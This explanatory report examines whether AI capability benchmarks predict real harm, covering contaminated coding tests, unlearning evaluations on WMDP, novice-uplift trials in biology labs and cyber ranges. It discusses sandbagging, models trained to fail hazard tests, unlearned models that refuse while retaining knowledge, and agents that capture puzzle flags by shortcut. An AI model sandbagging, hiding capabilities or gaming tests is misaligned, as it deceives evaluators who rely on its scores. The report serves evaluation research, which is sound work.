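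Contamination can help a model score above such a limit. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned both the parameter and the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. This is strong evidence that they had seen some of the material in training, though it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

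OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are faulty.

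The faults can lower or raise scores, because some hidden tests reject correct solutions and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The best model scored 80.3%, but only 70% of the tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have done so because the tests were lax, because it guessed what they checked for or because it had seen the answers. OpenAI's second audit doesn't address contamination. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

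### Low scores after unlearning

A developer nearly always benefits from a high score on an ordinary benchmark, but on a test of hazardous knowledge, a low score may spare it restrictions, while a high one can help it sell the model to scientists. Contamination raises the score. Training the model to fail the test lowers it, and so does sandbagging, which requires no effort from the developer. A model could also have memorised some questions and learned to avoid others, and its total score would look normal. Developers can also game a refusal benchmark by training a model to decline the published requests without making it more likely to decline similar ones.

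Low scores are hard to interpret in unlearning research. CUT, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, changes a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and keeps that activity close to the original on harmless text. If it works, accuracy on WMDP falls towards the guessing rate of 25%, while general ability stays about the same. But if a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest WMDP score, the model is being tuned to do badly on that test, and the score may overstate how much hazardous knowledge was removed.

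Refusals can hide knowledge, as they did in the SciGuard test. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, compared nine unlearning methods, using WMDP's biology questions among other tests. One method trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. That model often declined open questions about the forbidden material but still did well on the multiple-choice version, so it had kept much of the knowledge. Gu and colleagues therefore ask again after a refusal and count how often the model refuses both times.

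Gu and colleagues also added an "I don't know" option to the multiple-choice questions. Some models that had gone through another type of unlearning chose it often, but they were responding to its position or format rather than its meaning. When the researchers replaced the option's text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, a model could go on choosing it just as often. When they shuffled the positions of the options, these models chose it at close to the rate expected by chance. The models' general abilities had also suffered badly.

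Unlearned knowledge sometimes comes back after a little retraining. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, tested this with questions about fictitious authors, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. They made models unlearn 400 question-and-answer pairs, retrained them briefly on 40 of the pairs, and measured the average probability the models then gave to the correct answers across the set. For a model that had never seen the material, the average rose by 0.05, which is what the 40 examples alone can teach. It rose by 0.15 after unlearning with their own method, SHRED, and by 0.67 after unlearning with RMU, a method they credit to WMDP's creators. RMU had evidently left much of the material easy to recover. The experiment didn't use WMDP, so it doesn't show how much hazardous biology knowledge would return. The risk is greatest for openly released models, which anyone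 can retrain.

A score can also fall because unlearning has damaged a model's knowledge of a whole subject. WMDP comes with a "forget corpus", a collection of documents for models to unlearn. Hu and colleagues found that the assumption that unlearning what these documents teach removes the answers to the benchmark's questions "holds only weakly". They searched the corpus for the longer words in each correct answer and found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then examined five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one document taught anything relevant to its question. In another case, the word "special" in an answer about passwords had matched "specially" in a document about attacking the memory of Android phones.

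From this they estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is very rough, since one match out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. It is also higher than their figures imply, since a fifth of 46.1% is about 9%. They didn't check the biology matches this way, so the finding is mainly about cybersecurity. The finding would still explain why SHRED, which targets specific information in the corpus, lowers the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points. RMU lowers it much more, and Hu and colleagues think it does so by disrupting reasoning about the whole subject. If they are right, the method with the lowest WMDP score may be the one that damages the model most broadly.

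This evidence does not show that unlearning always fails. A low score is more convincing if the model also does poorly when the same material is tested in another format, gains no more from brief retraining than a model that never learned the material, and still does well in neighbouring harmless subjects. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are useful for such comparisons because their training data excluded most of the hazardous text.

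### What a held-out split can detect

A held-out split is a set of test questions that the evaluator keeps from developers and out of training data. If the evaluator assigns questions to the public and private sets at random, the two should be equally difficult, and a model should score about the same on both. A higher public score suggests that the model memorised the public questions, or at least that something about them helped it. If the public score is much lower, such as 30% against 55% on the private questions, someone has probably trained the model to fail the public ones.

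The public and private questions will also share any flaw in how people wrote them. If the correct option is usually the longest, a model can exploit that as easily on the private questions as on the public ones. Hidden tests that reject correct answers can also affect both sets, and an important skill that the benchmark leaves out will be missing from both. Equal scores therefore show that a result isn't specific to the public questions, but not that the questions measure anything dangerous. They also wouldn't show that unlearning had removed the knowledge, since refusals and damage to the model's knowledge of a whole subject lower both scores.

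Small private sets also miss a lot. Suppose a model gets 85% on 300 public questions and 78% on 100 private ones. The 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.09

so the gap is 7 points, give or take 9. The true gap could be 16 points, or the private questions could even be slightly easier for the model. Writing more public questions would hardly help, because the margin would still be 8 points with an unlimited supply of them. With 200 private questions, a gap of 7 points would only just be distinguishable from zero.

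Li and colleagues compared public and withheld biology questions, but with only 122 withheld questions, they could easily have missed a gap of less than about 9 points for a model that gets half of them right. The withheld questions were also the most sensitive ones, not a random sample. Evaluators can learn more from a small set by looking at several related models, as Zhang and colleagues did. A 7-point gap in one model may be due to chance, but a gap in nearly every model from the same developer is harder to attribute to chance. This requires the models to make somewhat different mistakes, since otherwise a set of private questions that happened to be harder would lower all their scores.

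### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Keeping questions secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in them. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly because they thought private testing was holding back research on hazardous capabilities and ways to reduce them. Private tests also tended to cover a few specific routes to harm, so a low score was weak evidence about other routes. Because WMDP was public, O'Brien and colleagues were able to discover how many of its correct answers a model could pick without reading the question.

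Outsiders also criticised SWE-Bench Pro well before OpenAI gave up on it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the test. The discussion includes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the project and got no reply. An outsider could not have audited a secret test. But SWE-bench's tasks came from public code, which is also how the models got to see the answers.

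Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. They couldn't keep it completely secret, because testing a company's model means sending the company the questions. They believed that companies don't usually train on such data, but held back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked. That seems a good arrangement for school maths. Developers of a biological weapons test can't promise to publish every question eventually, since some may always be dangerous. They could publish the safer questions after retiring them, and let outside specialists inspect the rest under confidentiality agreements.

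Confidential review is particularly important when a developer writes and runs its own private test. The people who train the model may be the only ones who know the questions, and their choices could overfit to those questions. An outside evaluator who controls both the questions and the number of attempts avoids most of this problem.

Evaluators could also design the private part to differ from the public part, so that it is less likely to share the same flaws. The table lists three ways to do this.

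| Split by | What stays private | What a much lower private score would suggest | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Questions about a different type of attacker or stage of an attack | The model's skill is narrower than its public score implies | The private topics may be harder |
| Date | Questions based on findings published after the model's training data end | The model relies on remembered answers | Some new findings may be impossible to infer from older ones |
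| Task format | The same material as open questions or practical tasks | The model relies on clues in the answer options | Open questions are usually harder, even for people who know the subject |

A split by threat model would be especially useful for testing unlearning. A developer could remove what it knows the public test covers and leave related dangerous knowledge in place, and the model would then score higher on the private questions than on the public ones. A split by date is the best protection against memorised answers, but evaluators would need to keep writing new questions. A split by format would probably take the least work, because the experts don't have to find new material.

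All three lose the main advantage of random assignment, that the two parts are equally difficult. Evaluators can partly make up for this by giving both parts to human experts and to models that predate the benchmark. Suppose experts score 10 points lower on the private part, older models 12 points lower, and a new model 30 points lower. Difficulty explains perhaps 10 or 12 points of the new model's drop, and the developer should have to explain the rest before anyone relies on the public score.

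## Whether high model scores become human success in the laboratory

Even a score confirmed on private questions measures only how well a model works alone. A person using the model has to ask good questions, notice errors in the answers and then do the work by hand. In February 2026, two teams published studies of how much a model's skill helps novices, one using tasks on a computer and the other using tasks in a laboratory. Participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between the results probably have little to do with differences between the models.

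### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices eight sets of tasks, including VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Everyone could search the internet, and in one condition participants could also consult several models. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who used the internet but no models, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

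The 4.16 multiple is large partly because novices scored so low without models. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, puts average accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong. (Those rounded averages give a ratio of 3.4, so either the 4.16 comes from a different calculation or the averages are slightly off.) Scale AI, whose researchers led the study, presents it as evidence that a novice with a model can sometimes approximate years of study in hours. That reading is generous, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model, and the study doesn't show how they would have done with one.

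Six of the eight task sets also seem to depend on the same ten of the 57 participants. These ten had no science background and answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program in Python, and most of them did a single long task in one condition. Because each of the ten answered many questions, the results give a good estimate of how much the models helped them, but a much poorer one of how much the models would help other novices.

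### What users fail to get out of a model

The models often did better on their own than the novices who were using them. On VCT, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. The gap between the last two figures exaggerates how much performance is lost when novices use a model, because these novices didn't have the latest models. They did have o3, which had scored about twice as high as the virologists, or roughly 44%, on the text-only version of the test.

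A rough calculation shows how much help the novices may have lost. Suppose the model alone would answer 44% of the questions correctly. A novice using it gets one of these questions right with probability a, and gets a question that the model would have missed right with probability b. The novice's score is then

HAI = 0.44 × a + 0.56 × b

If novices rarely improve on the model, so that b is 2%, a score of 28% implies that a is about 61%. Novices would then be losing almost four in ten of the correct answers they could have had by giving the model the question and copying its reply. Some of these losses may have come from badly worded questions, and others from disagreements between models, which novices have no good way to settle.

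Inexperience with chatbots is only part of the explanation, since some participants had worked in model evaluation or prompt engineering. Motivation may also have played a part, because most of those doing the written tasks were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, and someone with a serious purpose might try harder. Safeguards seem to have mattered little, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

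A model's score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice today. But giving a model a question properly takes little knowledge of biology, so novices could close much of this gap just by getting better at using models. A model's uplift could then rise after release even if its benchmark score stayed the same.

One of the long tasks, on virology design, may understate how much a model can help. Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the published paper describing the underlying method, which probably narrowed the difference between the conditions. The models working alone didn't get the paper, and a refusal counted as zero, so their scores on this task are probably too low as well.

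### The Active Site trial

Before 2026 there was very little public evidence from real laboratories. In 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten novices attempted a laboratory workflow lasting several days. The pilot measured laboratory work rather than on-screen answers, but ten people are too few to support firm conclusions. Suppose there had been two groups of five, and four people succeeded with a model against one without. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

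*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

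Together, the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the materials were low-risk and no task used the product of another. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions on how to reach it. They chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

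The team chose the three companies' models for their scores on ProtocolQA, VCT and a set of questions about cloning, and used them without safety classifiers. The trial was therefore close to a direct test of whether models with high scores on those benchmarks help people succeed in the laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks. The last row of the table shows the main outcome, which the team registered in advance.

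| Task | What participants had to do | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | Measure very small volumes accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | Keep human cells growing over several generations | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Join pieces of DNA into specified rings | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | Make a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself | 18% | 12% |
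| RNA measurement (extension) | Work out how much RNA a sample contains | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the model group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result alone is compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

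### Signs of help in the smaller results

The clearest difference was in cell culture, which is surprising because the task relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. In the full groups, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

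These figures are suggestive at best. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks and made no adjustment for the number of tests. If the models had no effect at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below P = 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The shorter time and fewer attempts support the same conclusion, but they add little independent evidence because they come from the same people doing the same task.

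Participants with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the model group ahead on all but the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) The results for these steps are related, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. If the models mainly helped people get started, the model group would tend to stay ahead on later steps without further help. A statistical analysis of how far each participant got put the probability of a positive effect between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

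To use all the success and failure data at once, the team fitted a Bayesian model after the trial had ended. It has roughly this form:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = αⱼ + βⱼMᵢ + uᵢ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that participant i succeeds at task j, αⱼ reflects how easy the task is, and uᵢ is the participant's general skill. Mᵢ is 1 for participants with access to the models and 0 for those without, so βⱼ is the effect of the models on that task. The method assumes that the effects on different tasks are related and pulls the noisiest estimates towards the average. This lets a task that few people completed contribute to the result without dominating it.

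The team estimates that access to the models multiplies the chance of success on a new, similar task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is mild evidence of a modest benefit and stronger evidence against a very large one.

### How much a null result can exclude

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Both they and outside forecasters were too optimistic. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team calculates that it had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Starting from the internet group's 6.6%, these correspond to completion rates of about 12% and 17%.

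Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one continuous project, and the cloning task was simpler than usual. A person who passed all three core tasks would not necessarily be able to make a virus independently. The models might also have helped with some of the missing stages, such as planning and purchasing, so the trial may understate their usefulness.

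Some other artificial conditions may have lowered participants' success, and others may have raised it. Participants could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for advice, whereas a determined person could do both and continue for more than eight weeks. But the models ran without the classifiers that a member of the public would encounter.

The gap between the trial and the computer study is smaller than their headline ratios suggest. The interval for accuracy on the computer tasks starts at 2.63, just above where the interval for success on a typical laboratory task ends (2.62). But a ratio has less room to grow when people already do well. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. The gain on cell culture was about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the 12 that *Novice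 Uplift?* reports for the computer tasks. The odds of success still rose less on cell culture, by a factor of about 1.8 compared with 3.9 on the computer tasks.

### Explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the benchmarks overstate how much help a novice would get. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in VCT and LAB-Bench, using the field's technical vocabulary and including the relevant details. A novice may not know which details are relevant. An expert can also spot a bad suggestion and ask a better follow-up question, which might explain why trained researchers have reported good results from working with AI systems.

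Another possible explanation is that participants did not get all the help the models could have given, as in the computer study. Each participant's total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Manual techniques may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from a written explanation.

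Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple relationship between model use and success. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because struggling participants have more reason to ask for help. If they used the models most, the comparison could miss a real benefit.

The remaining explanation is that much of the advice was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues found this particularly in cloning, where participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but weren't noticeably quicker to submit a correct one. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were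 helping, while the internet group became more confident that models would have helped them.

### What the transcripts show

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND tested the last explanation directly (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). The team reconstructed participants' timelines from the study's records and examined their conversations with the models. They started with a part of the cloning task that involves no manual skill. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and decide how to join them. The researchers expected models to be good at this, and they could check each participant's choice in a laboratory notebook.

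According to the original analysis, 60 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the difficulty appeared to be almost entirely in the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore redid the count based on what each person used in their last attempt.

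| Stage of the cloning task | Participants remaining | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the people with the right materials, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded on the original count and 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count. Just over half of those who requested materials had made a mistake that manual skill could not have fixed.

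The recount weakens the case that hands-on skill was the only obstacle, but such skill could still matter a lot. The laboratory work remained the stage at which the largest share of people failed. If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes (32% of the model group) instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because people who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench.

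It is harder to say how much the wrong choices contributed to the lack of a difference between the two groups, because that depends on how often the internet group made the same mistakes. If they made just as many, better advice would have put the model group well ahead. A wrong notebook entry also doesn't prove that the advice was wrong, since the participant could have misunderstood a correct answer. But Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

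They also found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than newer models do. A model might answer an expert's carefully worded benchmark question correctly but get the same problem wrong when a novice leaves out half the details. All three explanations would then apply to the same conversation: the benchmark would overstate the help, the novice would be using the model badly, and the advice would be wrong. Evaluators could test for this cheaply by giving models the questions that novices asked in the trial, alongside expert versions.

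### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and suggest that a future trial could find greater uplift. That prediction is reasonable but untested. Correct advice on which DNA to use is a surrogate for success in the laboratory, and in their own data more than half of the people who got the DNA right still failed. Better advice may or may not also help them with the laboratory work.

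Recent benchmarks suggest that the advice itself is still far from perfect. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. The model has to adapt the protocol and track how a change affects later steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Counting only the best of several attempts recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the points the models had lost. A novice would get little of that benefit without knowing which attempt was best.

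*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) covers molecular cloning, the one task in the trial on which the model group did worse than the internet group. It tests planning with a single request, whereas in practice a scientist could answer the model's questions, report what went wrong and ask for a revised plan. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't measure whether models improve laboratory results, and cautions that agreement between graders doesn't establish that they are scientifically right.

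Clear feedback can make a real task easier than its surrogate. In *ABC-Bench*'s test with a physical laboratory robot, the model succeeded more often than in simulation. The researchers suspect that the model did not always check its work in the simulator, although it could have. In the physical test, it saw every error message and consistently fixed the error on its next attempt. A novice at a bench gets less useful feedback, because a failed culture may not show which step went wrong, whereas a computer reports an error and often its location.

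### Expert users

Developers' trials with experts are more recent than the Active Site trial, but they don't include laboratory work. In Anthropic's exercises with Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, graders judged written plans that nobody had to carry out. Like the computer study, these exercises measure how much a model improves a person's written work, but their participants are closer to the kind of user who might be able to act on it.

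Luca Righetti, another senior author of the Active Site trial, explains in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) why a laboratory trial with experts would be harder. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, the work would need stricter oversight, and new research, unlike a known protocol, has no established standard of success. He thinks researchers should start piloting such trials now. Until they do, the best laboratory evidence on uplift is about novices, who would probably get the least practical help from a model if they can't recognise its mistakes.

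### What the studies show about predictive validity

The Active Site trial was a fairly good check on the prediction that models able to outscore virologists on a troubleshooting test would make novices several times as successful in the laboratory. That prediction was probably wrong for the models of mid-2025. Righetti concludes that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from the benchmarks, but he warns that the trial may underestimate what people could do with practice using the models and better tools built around them.

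The team had chosen the models partly for their scores on cloning questions, but cloning was the only task on which the model group did worse. The difference was about two percentage points and could easily be chance. Still, high scores on a benchmark close in subject to the laboratory task did not guarantee a gain on that task, and the transcripts contain a plausible explanation.

Neither study tested the more basic prediction that models with higher scores give people more uplift. Both compared people who had access to several leading models with people who had none. To test it, researchers would need to give different groups models with clearly different VCT scores and check whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better.

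Righetti considers it straightforward to add another model to a trial, because most of the costs are fixed once the participants are there. Telling the models apart would take many more participants, however. For a test with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates. If 10% of people finish the core tasks with a weaker model and 15% with a stronger one, each group needs about 680 people. For a difference between 60% and 70% on a single task such as cell culture, it needs about 350. The Active Site trial had about 77 people per group.

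Such trials would be expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively so. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop VCT and $2.9 million to develop LAB-Bench. Righetti sees the shortage of people who can run them, and the time they take, as bigger obstacles than money. Developers released four leading models while the Active Site trial was under way. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers apply to models released between trials.

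Researchers could use fewer participants if they measured progress on intermediate steps, where the groups in the Active Site trial differed more consistently. But a person can get further with a model and still fail to finish, and the eight-week trial was too short to show whether the extra progress would lead to more completed work given more time.

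## Whether cyber benchmarks predict attacks on real systems

Cybersecurity is a better field than biology for testing whether benchmarks predict real-world harm, because an AI agent can carry out an attack itself and the same commands work on a practice machine and on a company's server. Evaluators can therefore build tests that closely resemble real targets, sometimes from the same software. Real attacks also happen constantly and leave records, such as server logs, malicious code and the attackers' conversations with a model.

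Cyber benchmarks vary widely in how closely they resemble real attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on realistic networks, sorts earlier tests into puzzles, tasks that use flaws in real software, and tests that come closer to a live attack.

### Puzzles and real software flaws

An agent can sometimes find the hidden string, or "flag", in a Cybench puzzle without carrying out the attack the puzzle is supposed to require. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined the recorded steps of six models on several puzzle sets. On Cybench, the typical model recovered the flag in 36% of its runs, and only 62% of those recoveries were genuine. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 22% of runs demonstrated the intended skill. The paper concludes that the number of flags doesn't track capability.

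Real intruders also take shortcuts, such as using an exposed password, but a shortcut in a puzzle may exist only because of the puzzle's design, in which case it won't help against a real company. Puzzles also leave out most of an intrusion. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem gives reasons for building simulated networks instead, including that puzzles are unrealistic, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

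Tasks from real software are closer to real attacks. BountyBench, for example, uses flaws that companies paid people for reporting. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 tasks, 14 from Cybench and 416 from flaws in real software. Each task has three phases. The model first looks for a flaw and explains it, then shows that the flaw can be triggered (a "proof of concept"), and finally turns it into a working attack.

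A program checks the results for 401 of the 1,290 phases. To check an attack script, it runs the script on two fresh copies of the target, one with the flaw and one without. The script passes only if it works on the first copy and fails on the second, and nearly every script must also retrieve a secret that the program has just chosen at random. These checks prevent the model from passing with a remembered answer and block many of the shortcuts that inflate puzzle scores. However, the model receives the source code and, in the later phases, a description of the flaw. This is realistic for someone attacking a known flaw in open software, but it doesn't test whether the model could choose a target, get into its network or avoid notice.

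Refusals can hide a model's skill at these tasks, as they did in the SciGuard test. Five of the seven closed models in the study completed none of the risky requests, while three models that anyone can download completed 59% to 64% of them. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 came from filters that the provider runs around the model. Claude Opus 5.5, one of these five closed models, succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, compared with 60.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that completed some of the risky requests. Opus 5.5's score of zero on the risky requests predicts how it will behave behind its present filter, but gives little evidence of what an attacker could do with the model if the filter failed.

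Refusal counts can also overstate how much help a model withheld. Saebo and colleagues found 12 phases in which a filter stopped one of two models only after the model had left a working result in its workspace.

Saebo and colleagues did run a small check of predictive validity. Security experts had rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 according to how close it would bring someone to a working attack. The researchers then gave two downloadable models finished proofs of concept and asked them to complete the attacks. For the 24 tasks rated 3, this raised one model's successes from 14 to 17 and the other's from 11 to 18. For the 27 tasks rated 4, successes rose from 15 to 26 and from 21 to 26. The ratings therefore predicted something that the researchers measured separately. (The result for tasks rated 4 is nearly circular, since a proof of concept gets that rating if it already achieves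 the attacker's goal or needs only trivial changes to do so.)

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI calls its simulated networks "cyber ranges". One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. The table gives the completions AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

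| Reported in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | No completions |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

No model had completed either range before April. In that month's test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

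Three completions in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still beat the earlier one by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had got stuck there.

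Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent succeeds at each of the 32 steps with the same probability q, and that one failure ends the attempt. Then

P(completion) = q³²

A completion rate of 30% requires a per-step success rate of q ≈ 96.3%, and a completion rate of 60% requires q ≈ 98.4%. Raising q by only about two percentage points therefore doubles the completion rate, and a test of separate short tasks could easily miss a change that small.

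The same arithmetic shows why missing defences matter. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders and no defensive tools, and that an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms. The agent also starts with access to the network. Suppose that defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each step. The chance of completing all 32 steps would fall from 60% to

0.60 × 0.95³² ≈ 12%

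With a 1% chance per step, it would be about 43%. Results from a range without defenders therefore can't show whether a model would usually or rarely get through a defended network.

Other features of the tests make the scores too low. AISI capped each range attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. A well-funded attacker could pay for more. AISI draws the suitably narrow conclusion that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

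Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need defenders because simpler settings have become too easy for models. But tests with defenders cost much more, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are, so a score against one security team might not carry over to another.

AISI came closest to a real target when it tested several models on a separate copy of its own research platform, as described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but none of its data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. Several models found critical flaws that AISI's engineers had missed. One model combined five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150. A basic alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity,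 while a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal.

This is good evidence that the skills tested in ranges carry over to at least one working system. It doesn't provide a success rate to compare with range scores, and although it shows what the alarms detected, it doesn't show whether a security team would have responded in time. When the models only read the source code, they also reported many false or exaggerated problems, which experienced engineers had to sort through. An attacker without that experience might waste a lot of effort on flaws that can't be exploited.

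### Whether puzzle rankings match range rankings

If a model's rank on short tasks matched its rank on ranges, evaluators could mostly rely on the short tasks, which are cheaper to run. The two rankings have agreed so far for the top models, since Mythos Preview improved on earlier models on both kinds of test. They agree less well for two downloadable models, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares with Anthropic's models on 70 short tasks and on The Last Ones.

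| Model | Comparable model on short tasks | Comparable model on The Last Ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

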